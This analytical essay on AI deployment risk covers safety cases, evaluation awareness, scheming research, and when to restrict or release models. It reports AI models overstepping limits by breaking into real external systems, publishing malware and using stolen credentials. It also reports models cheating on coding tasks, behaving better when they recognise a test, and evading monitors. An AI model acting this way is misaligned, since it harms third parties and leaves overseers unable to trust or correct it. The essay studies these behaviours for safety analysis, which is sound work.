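Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". It thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" had made it less sure of its reasoning (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

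A reviewer's risk estimate should include the chance that the argument for low risk is wrong, so surprising incidents can raise the estimate even if the argument hasn't changed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is unsound. A reviewer who thinks the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound should put the overall risk at about 2 in 10,000. If surprising incidents raise that 1% to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 11 in 10,000.

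The incidents were evidence about how well developers understand and contain their models, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it says the higher rating reflects uncertainty and not new evidence. Even where the incidents did not contradict a particular claim, they gave reviewers a reason to trust arguments of this kind less.

Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal documents and messages, to check the draft section for omissions and misstatements. The model wrote that the increase was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, and that one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said it would have addressed some of them in more detail if it had had more time.

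### When safeguards share an assumption

A company might have three safeguards against sabotage: an alignment audit, an automated monitor, and employees who review important changes. If each fails to stop a misaligned model 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that all three work only if the model cannot hide what it is doing, and that there is a 5% chance this assumption is false. If it is false, every safeguard fails. The chance that all three fail is then:

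0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

That is roughly 50 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared assumption. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would leave the total at about 5%, while halving the chance that the assumption is false would nearly halve it. The company would gain much more from testing the assumption, or from adding a safeguard that works even against a model that can hide, such as cutting off its access to sensitive systems.

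A failure of the assumption would increase the risk even if it only weakened the safeguards. If it raised each safeguard's failure rate to only 50%, all three would fail together about 0.7% of the time, seven times the rate for independent safeguards.

Claim 1 is the main shared assumption in Anthropic's argument. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. Two checks that rely on a model's account of itself can also both fail for the same reason, and Anthropic found a milder example of this when it later studied real incidents involving its models. Mythos 5 had reasoned that the systems it was attacking were simulated. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, the monitor accepted the same reasoning.

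Reviewers can check whether claims in a safety case rest on a shared assumption by supposing each important assumption false and marking every claim that would lose its support. If most of the claims depend on one assumption, reviewers should not multiply the claims' probabilities as if they were independent.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, goes through the August argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He welcomes the report and agrees that near-term catastrophe is unlikely, but he had expected stronger arguments and came away somewhat less reassured than before. He would rate the risk at least "low" and is inclined to say "medium".

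He accepts that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model good at concealment might recognize and underperform in. He also questions how quickly Anthropic would notice misconduct, since it found several real break-ins by its models only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts after OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure. This is a strong objection to any claim that assumes misconduct would have been noticed.

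Mowshowitz doubts that misalignment is much less dangerous when it is confined to some contexts. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it could gain a great deal. Either condition would be rare in tests but present in the situations that matter most. He also finds Claim 6 hard to believe. If a model were misaligned in most contexts and nobody had noticed, Anthropic's understanding of its models would be badly wrong, and it would be odd to expect the company's safeguards to work.

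He objects that Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained why each was under control, which doesn't show how it would cope with a danger it had not listed. He suggests that such a list would be better evidence if, like a held-out test set, it contained dangers nobody had prepared for. He also thinks the focus on deliberate harm is too narrow, because much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of models pursuing something else.

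He also finds a problem in the ratings themselves. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" in Claim 8. The total risk includes that risk, so on this reading it could not have been rated "very low" in August, however strong the rest of the argument was. Neither term is strictly defined, so it is hard to say how much the difference matters. Companies could avoid the confusion by attaching even rough probability ranges to their labels.

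Anthropic concedes several of these points in its list of limitations. It says the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than expected. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic makes such concessions without changing its conclusions. This is not entirely fair, because Anthropic did raise its overall rating to account for uncertainty, but most of the individual claims keep their original wording.

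Outside reviewers gave the rating some support. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on METR's behalf, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes their verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. That position is reasonable, but it means METR's agreement is little evidence of whether the same method will work for the next model.

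### Tests that models recognize

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters more for misalignment than for most other risks, because an audit of how a model tends to behave is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the audit. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that its models may detect tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that they may also understand its monitoring better than the company thinks.

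In an experiment described in the August report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by cheating. The model often cheated on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the same setup as a test for cheating, often reasoning that the test called for restraint. The version from before this training showed no significant change. The trained model's good behavior in an obvious test was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a less obvious one.

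A model that recognizes it is being tested may still have good intentions. Anthropic notes that a model might do poorly on a test of dishonesty because it is reluctant to be dishonest, or because a poor score would improve its chances of deployment. The score would be the same in both cases, so researchers can look for signs of the right explanation in the model's written reasoning or internal activity, though neither method is fully reliable.

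A model can also learn to do well on an audit without recognizing the audit, if material from it gets into the training data. Mythos 5's review of the draft pointed out that a mechanism meant to keep such material out had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked. Good results on the leaked evaluations should count for less.

More realistic tests help, and so does monitoring the model during limited use by staff. For Model 2, Anthropic began with a small internal deployment in areas with better controls. It reviewed the model beforehand, but the review was short and relied mostly on earlier versions. Starting with a small deployment is sensible if the first users are well monitored, because problems can then appear in ordinary work before the model has much access.

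### Is there evidence of scheming?

Much of the worry about hidden misalignment concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers would reject. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argued that the evidence for scheming was weak. They compared research on it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers then were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

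Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the AI studies. A single dramatic transcript can attract attention without showing how often the behavior occurs. Many studies had no control condition, so readers couldn't tell what had caused the behavior. If a model threatens an engineer in a story about its own replacement, for example, researchers should also run the story without the replacement, and with instructions that do not push the model toward a goal. Without those comparisons, they can't rule out that the model is just continuing the story it was given. The group also objected to words such as "wants" and "believes" where a plainer description would do. They did not rule out scheming, and they wanted better research on it.

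Later simulations answered only part of this criticism. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in July 2026 that leading models had covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. The evidence therefore no longer depends only on the 2025 experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. But the new scenarios were artificial too, and Uuk and colleagues gave studies of such behavior weak grades largely because of doubts about whether the results would hold in the real world.

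The real incidents are harder to dismiss. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

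Anthropic's researchers then ran the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues had found missing. They restarted the models partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the exercise, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

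The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. They found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other models and no attempt to conceal what had happened. This is serious misalignment, but not scheming. The incidents therefore don't undermine Summerfield and colleagues' doubts about scheming, but anyone who took those doubts as a reason not to worry about misalignment was wrong.

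The incidents also support the warning about reading beliefs into models. In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation and so appeared to believe it. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Taking a model's words at face value can make it look more innocent than it is, as well as more sinister.

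Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. It has since built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though always after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests.

Anthropic wrote its August claim about known misalignment before it reached these conclusions. The September findings provide little information about unknown misalignment, but they changed the company's view of how much damage the known kinds can do. A reviewer repeating the August calculation should therefore assign a higher expected harm to known misalignment, especially for tests and research in which models run without the safeguards that protect the public.

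## How much evidence should justify a restriction

Tests, trials and safety cases give reviewers an uncertain estimate of a risk. Whether reviewers should restrict the model depends on who has to prove what, and on how much harm would come from restricting it unnecessarily or from failing to restrict it if it is dangerous.

### Two standards of proof

If a company restricts a model only after someone has shown that it is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on people who want a restriction, and the company misses more hazards. Restricting the model until someone has ruled out the danger shifts that burden to people who want a release, and leads to more needless blocks.

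A reviewer can require proof of danger before adding safeguards, or proof of safety before releasing a model without them. Both standards lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but they diverge in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. The first standard would allow such a model to be released without new safeguards, while the second would require them.

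No one can rule out a danger completely, because a test result gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Reviewers who want proof of safety must therefore decide how much doubt to accept. Some industries set numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

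Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with a clear limit on how much risk is acceptable. They recommend that companies set one and use it to choose their capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

### Acting on doubt in 2025

The leading companies have nonetheless moved toward requiring proof of safety for the most severe risks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections against misuse and theft than any of its earlier models had needed. It applied these protections even though it had not determined that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons enough to reach the threshold for requiring them.

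Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. On this evidence, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections. Its policy at the time required them unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly on the same tests and did not come close to the threshold, so the policy did not automatically require the stronger protections for every new model.

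Anthropic also limited the harm its restrictions would do if they proved unnecessary. Its new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons and were meant to block extended help with a weapons project, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Vetted organizations could get exemptions. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters might still block some legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

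OpenAI took a similar approach to biology that summer. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company rejected the idea that it should "wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. It was investing in laboratory studies with novices but did not wait for their results. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3, a model it considered below the High threshold, and used that experience to fix problems in them.

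In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

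The precaution made the models less useful to scientists. OpenAI trained them to give the general public high-level explanations but withhold detailed laboratory instructions and troubleshooting, even in ordinary fields such as immunology. It planned to give vetted institutions fuller access. NTI was judging how to act under uncertainty when it praised the precaution, so its praise isn't evidence that the danger was present.

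By December 2025, OpenAI was extending this approach to cybersecurity. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that the company was assuming new models could pose High risk in this area. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity two months later.

### Astra

OpenAI's Astra model was a test of the same approach at a higher risk tier. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On August 7, 2026, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

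OpenAI paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. While Astra's status was uncertain, OpenAI did not impose the halt in development that its framework prescribes for Critical models. It continued smaller-scale training but, as it explained on August 18, kept its largest planned training run on hold.

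Over the next few weeks, OpenAI looked for better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the model had seen the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

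The tests led by human experts were more informative. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On September 1, OpenAI classified the model as Critical. These results are strong evidence of the ability described in the threshold, although OpenAI gave details of only a few targets and the threshold refers to "many" systems. The company still had to judge how far the ability would generalize.

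OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the classification, with stronger safeguards. In tests with known methods of getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI used further filters and monitors to catch what got through. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

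OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack on its own initiative. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

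OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but released it even though it could not rule out that the model would evade monitoring. Applying a stricter standard to the danger than to the safeguards can be reasonable if the remaining risk is small enough, but a company that says it errs on the side of caution should explain why it does not apply the same caution to its safeguards.

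### Anthropic's move to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's earlier policies listed the protections a model would need at each level of capability, and implied that the company would pause if it could not provide them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It instead describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and does not specify which tests and safeguards should support the argument.

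The policy calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and making that argument takes more work as the danger grows. If the risk that a model will sabotage its developer is "merely plausible", a fairly simple case may be enough, perhaps that the model lacks the necessary abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably need evidence from monitoring, limits on the model's access, and tests of whether it tends to deceive. Once models can do most AI research, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of whether the models have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

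If crossing a fixed threshold triggers expensive protections or a pause, a company has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for the change. When requirements rise gradually, a company has less to gain from interpreting a single test in its own favor.

However, the new standard is harder for outsiders to enforce. They could check whether a company had a listed safeguard, but there is no agreed definition of a "strong" argument, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. It also recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it regardless of what competitors do. It does commit to delay in some circumstances, such as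 when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its implied promise to pause. They still view the new policy fairly positively, because they doubted Anthropic would have kept the promise and preferred that it be open about this. Their assessment of Anthropic's honesty is fair, but the new policy leaves the public with less protection if the risk does become unacceptable.

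The policy also requires Anthropic to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. Few companies show how they would make that comparison, but the basic logic is simple.

### When to block

Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model causes a harm that blocking it would prevent. Let *H* be the size of that harm and *C* the cost of blocking, including what users lose. Release costs *p* × *H* on average, and blocking costs *C*. The company should block when:

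*p* × *H* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

Suppose a delay long enough to remove the danger would cost $50 million and the harm would cost $100 billion. The company should delay the release if the probability of harm is above $50 million divided by $100 billion, which is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. All figures in this example are invented.

A $5 million safeguard that removed 90% of the risk would save 0.9 × *p* × *H* on average, so it would be worth buying when *p* is above $5 million ÷ $90 billion, or about 0.006%. That is roughly a ninth of the probability needed to justify the delay.

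The safeguard also weakens the case for a block. Once it is in place, a block would remove only the remaining tenth of the risk and cost $45 million more than the safeguard. The block is worth the extra cost only if *p* is above 0.45%. The table shows the average total cost of each choice, with the cheapest in bold.

| Probability of harm without safeguards | Release without safeguards | Release with the safeguard | Block |
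|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | **$1 million** | $5.1 million | $50 million |
| 0.01% | $10 million | **$6 million** | $50 million |
| 0.2% | $200 million | **$25 million** | $50 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $105 million | **$50 million** |

At 0.2%, a reviewer who considered only blocking or an unguarded release would choose to block, even though blocking costs twice as much as a guarded release. Reviewers could be making many needless blocks because they don't consider a guarded release.

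Reviewers also have to use the probability of the harm in the formula, not the probability that the model has a dangerous ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and a model with it would have a 1% chance of leading to the harm if released without safeguards. The probability to use is then 20% × 1%, or 0.2%. It should cover only the marginal risk, so attacks that would happen anyway do not count.

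The hardest inputs are value judgments. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. A company that considers mass deaths worse than any equivalent financial loss can use a higher figure for *H*, but it should say so. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer would apply the rule more widely. They want developers to estimate the total risk to society from their whole approach, including dangers nobody has identified, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. Reviews of individual releases can miss that the total risk has become too high.

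### What weak evidence can justify

Weak evidence can justify a cheap response without justifying an expensive one. If reviewers use a credible threat model and a few suggestive tests to estimate the probability of harm at 0.01%, the safeguard in the example saves $4 million on average, while a block would cost five times as much as the harm it prevented. A described causal path with little testing behind it may therefore justify monitoring a model but not banning it.

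Monitoring also produces evidence. The company can tighten its controls if people start trying to misuse the model and relax them if they do not. A ban prevents harm from the model's use but provides no information about how people would have used it, so if the evidence for the ban was weak, it may stay weak.

There are several steps between monitoring and a complete block. OpenAI's 2025 biology plan mentions delaying a release, limiting who can use a model, and turning off certain features. Suppose that releasing the model in the example only to vetted users would cost $20 million in lost benefits and remove 95% of the risk. Limited release would be the best choice if the probability of harm were between 0.3% and 0.6%. Below that range, the cheaper safeguard would be better, and above it, blocking the release would be.

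When monitoring of OpenAI's research models raises an alert of the highest priority, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a strict standard can make sense because stopping one job for an afternoon disrupts little, so doubt is enough to justify it. Holding back a whole model would be far more disruptive, and needs better evidence or a much larger possible harm.

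Companies still hold back whole models. In November 2026, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding a model back is easier to justify if the company uses the time to fix a specific weakness, because releasing the same model later may only delay the harm.

Graduated responses work poorly when a company lets people download a model, because the company cannot adjust its controls afterward. The case for blocking is therefore stronger for a downloadable model than for one that runs on the company's servers, even if both have the same abilities.

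### When a test is worth waiting for

Reviewers who are unsure can ask for another test, but waiting is useful only if some result would change their decision. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous ability and that, if it does, releasing it without the safeguard has a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion harm. Without more information, the best choice is to release with the safeguard, at an average cost of $25 million.

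Suppose the company could run the imperfect test described earlier, which would raise the 20% figure to about 64% after an alarm and lower it to about 7.7% after a clean result. After an alarm, the guarded release would cost about $69 million on average, so the company should block for $50 million. After a clean result, the guarded release would cost about $13 million. The company can expect an alarm 22% of the time, which makes the average cost with the test:

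0.22 × $50 million + 0.78 × $12.7 million ≈ $21 million

The test therefore saves about $4 million. If each week of delay costs $2 million, it is worth waiting up to about two weeks for the result. Even a perfect test would save only $15 million, so the company should not wait two months for one.

Without the safeguard, the same imperfect test would be worthless, because the company should block the release whatever the result. Even after a clean result, an unguarded release would have an expected cost of about $77 million. Reviewers can avoid a lot of needless delay by writing down beforehand what they would do after each result.

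The calculation also supports METR's proposal to run large laboratory trials about twice a year instead of before each release, because delaying a release for a year-long trial is rarely worthwhile.

### Can any imagined catastrophe justify a block?

The decision rule seems open to abuse, because anyone who wants to stop a release could describe a larger disaster. If the imagined harm is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, blocking a release at a cost of $50 million is worthwhile even if the probability of harm is only 1 in 2 million.

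A restriction is justified only if there is some reason to think that releasing the model makes the harm more likely than blocking it does. Someone may imagine that a model will cause a plague, but someone else can just as easily imagine that it will help stop one. Without an account of how either would happen, the two possibilities cancel out, however many deaths they involve.

When someone does describe the steps, reviewers can estimate the probability of each. If the harm requires five steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall probability is 1 in 100,000. For a harm of $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 million, which is too small to justify even the $5 million safeguard.

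This method can also make a serious risk look trivial. A reviewer can split any path into many steps, treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities to get a number near zero. In practice, an attacker skilled enough to complete four difficult steps will probably manage the fifth. Reviewers should therefore estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, and look for routes around the hardest step.

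These checks do not fully solve the problem for the very largest harms. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in 10 million, and the threshold for the $100 trillion harm lies between them, so the formula can't settle such a case. Koessler and colleagues advise letting risk estimates inform a decision without determining it, which makes sense here. Reviewers can still choose measures that would be worth their cost across most of the plausible range of risk. They should also consider the total cost, because a hundred $5 million safeguards, each justified by a different speculative scenario, would cost $500 million.

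### When others bear the harm

The rule counts harm to everyone, but a company may count mainly what it would have to pay. Suppose it expects to lose at most $2 billion from the $100 billion disaster, because it has no more money for victims to claim. If it bears the whole $50 million cost of a delay, its threshold for blocking is $50 million ÷ $2 billion, or 2.5%, which is 50 times the threshold for society. The company would also have no financial reason to buy the $5 million safeguard until the probability of harm reached about 0.28%, although society would benefit from it at 0.006%.

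Restrictions can harm outsiders too. A biologist who cannot get help with a vaccine, or a security team that finds a flaw too late, may lose far more than the company loses in sales. A developer that worried mostly about bad publicity could therefore restrict too much. For catastrophic risks, though, the harm to outsiders that a developer ignores is usually much larger than the benefit to them that it ignores, so the financial incentive mostly favors release.

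The same incentive can affect the estimates. Collman and colleagues argue that companies avoid calculating their total risk because an honest answer would alarm investors and lawmakers. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and they do not prove that motive. Koessler and colleagues also warn that numerical risk limits could encourage artificially low estimates, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

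Anthropic's policy limits the problem somewhat. If the company justifies a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total is small. Companies could go further by publishing the values they used for *p*, *H* and *C*. Outsiders could then check whether *H* covered the harm to the public or only the harm to the company.

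### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is weak, and their arguments apply to companies too. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it. They favored testing before release, more disclosure by developers and monitoring for harm afterward. Rules based on a mistaken idea of the danger can divert money and attention from reducing a better-understood risk.

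Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to speculative estimates also applies to the decision rule. Forecasters who predict elections have a record that others can check. By contrast, if one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, many years without a catastrophe would fit both predictions. A formula that depends on such a number can make a guess look like a calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In a deployment review, this favors monitoring and repairs to known weaknesses over bans. It is also a good argument against giving up a sure benefit to prevent a harm when nobody can justify an estimate of its probability.

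Stephen Casper and colleagues reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence is not neutral, because AI companies control much of the relevant information and influence which questions researchers study. Evidence also accumulates sooner for harms that are familiar or easy to measure than for new ones. Tobacco companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation for decades. Casper and colleagues want governments to require measures that reveal risks, such as registering models, documenting risk assessments and giving outside researchers access. Such rules need less proof than a ban because they cost less and produce the missing evidence.

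Bommasani and colleagues agree with Casper and colleagues more than the two groups' rhetoric suggests, since both want developers to test and disclose more. They disagree mainly about what to do until there is better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues worry about rules that go beyond the evidence, while Casper and colleagues worry that companies will use the lack of evidence as an excuse to do nothing.

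Collman and colleagues, who take a stricter view, reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none properly accounted for tests that fail to detect a dangerous ability, or had a process for assigning probabilities to risks. One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to leave highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. They argue that poor understanding is not evidence of safety, and that Anthropic could instead justify the omission by arguing that the risk of catastrophe was below some stated figure.

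That criticism points to a real gap, though the documents have changed since. Anthropic's Risk Reports now give an overall assessment, but in words such as "low" rather than numbers. Collman and colleagues would want a number, even a guess, because others could then challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on that guess.

Each position is reasonable for different decisions. In the earlier example, if one reviewer put the probability of harm at 0.01% and a colleague put it at 0.2%, their estimates would differ by a factor of 20, but both should choose the guarded release. If they wrote the numbers down, they would see that the difference didn't affect their decision. If the colleague's estimate were 1%, they would disagree about whether to block the model, and the company would need better evidence than either reviewer's guess.

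## Reviews that blocked or approved too readily

Past decisions can test these criteria. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but skeptics doubted that either model was as dangerous as its developer feared. In four other cases, OpenAI or Anthropic approved something that then went wrong, or relied on a safeguard that was not running.

### Judging a decision apart from its outcome

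Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable once people know it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told that the war ended in a particular way judged that ending more likely, given the facts in the account, than did people who were not told how it ended. A related mistake, outcome bias, is to judge a decision by how it turned out.

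Judging deployment reviews by their outcomes can easily make sound approvals look careless and reckless ones look sound, because reviews deal in small probabilities. Suppose a company makes 100 releases, each with benefits that justify a 1% chance of some harm. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even though every decision was sound. A reckless company that takes a 10% risk five times has a 59% chance of causing no harm.

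It is fairer to judge a review decision by what reviewers knew at the time and what they could easily have found out than by its outcome. If only what they knew counted, a company could excuse any mistake by not looking for risks. The outcome is still useful evidence about how risky the next model will be.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fairly convincing prose. It published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company said it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics complained that outsiders could not check this claim, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

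The evidence for withholding the full GPT-2 model was thin. OpenAI had described how the harm could happen and had samples of the model's writing, but nobody had tested whether a propagandist with GPT-2 would do better than one who paid people to write. The added risk of releasing it also shrank during the year. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had already released in August. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

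That clean record doesn't prove the February decision was wrong, because the full model was unavailable for most of the period. A short delay also did little harm, since few people depended on a text generator in 2019 and researchers could study the smaller versions. Withholding the model for the first months was therefore reasonable caution, though the evidence was weak. Once anyone could download the Brown graduates' copy, withholding the original achieved very little, so the last two months or so were a needless but minor block.

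A controlled trial comparing how quickly people could write convincing fakes with and without GPT-2 would have helped OpenAI decide sooner. GPT-2 would not have needed special treatment under the criteria OpenAI adopted in 2025, because spam and fake articles fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The makers of these products had tried to secure them, so the results were evidence of what the model could do under realistic conditions. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, through a program called Project Glasswing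 that was meant to give defenders a head start.

Outside opinion that month was mixed. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, stressed that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That uncertainty is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview could have broken into a bank, but it is less reassuring about the browser flaws, because an attacker who can exploit a popular browser can harm many people who have no security team.

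The restriction's effect is harder to judge. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos 1 access status*, a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that by May 22 maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws they had been told about, or about 6%. At that pace, a delay of a few months would leave most of the flaws unpatched. The Next Web also reports that a few contractors gained unauthorized access to several Anthropic models and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

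Rivals were catching up too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's forecast, which already assumed cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, argues that by August equally capable models such as GLM 5.3 were available without similar limits.

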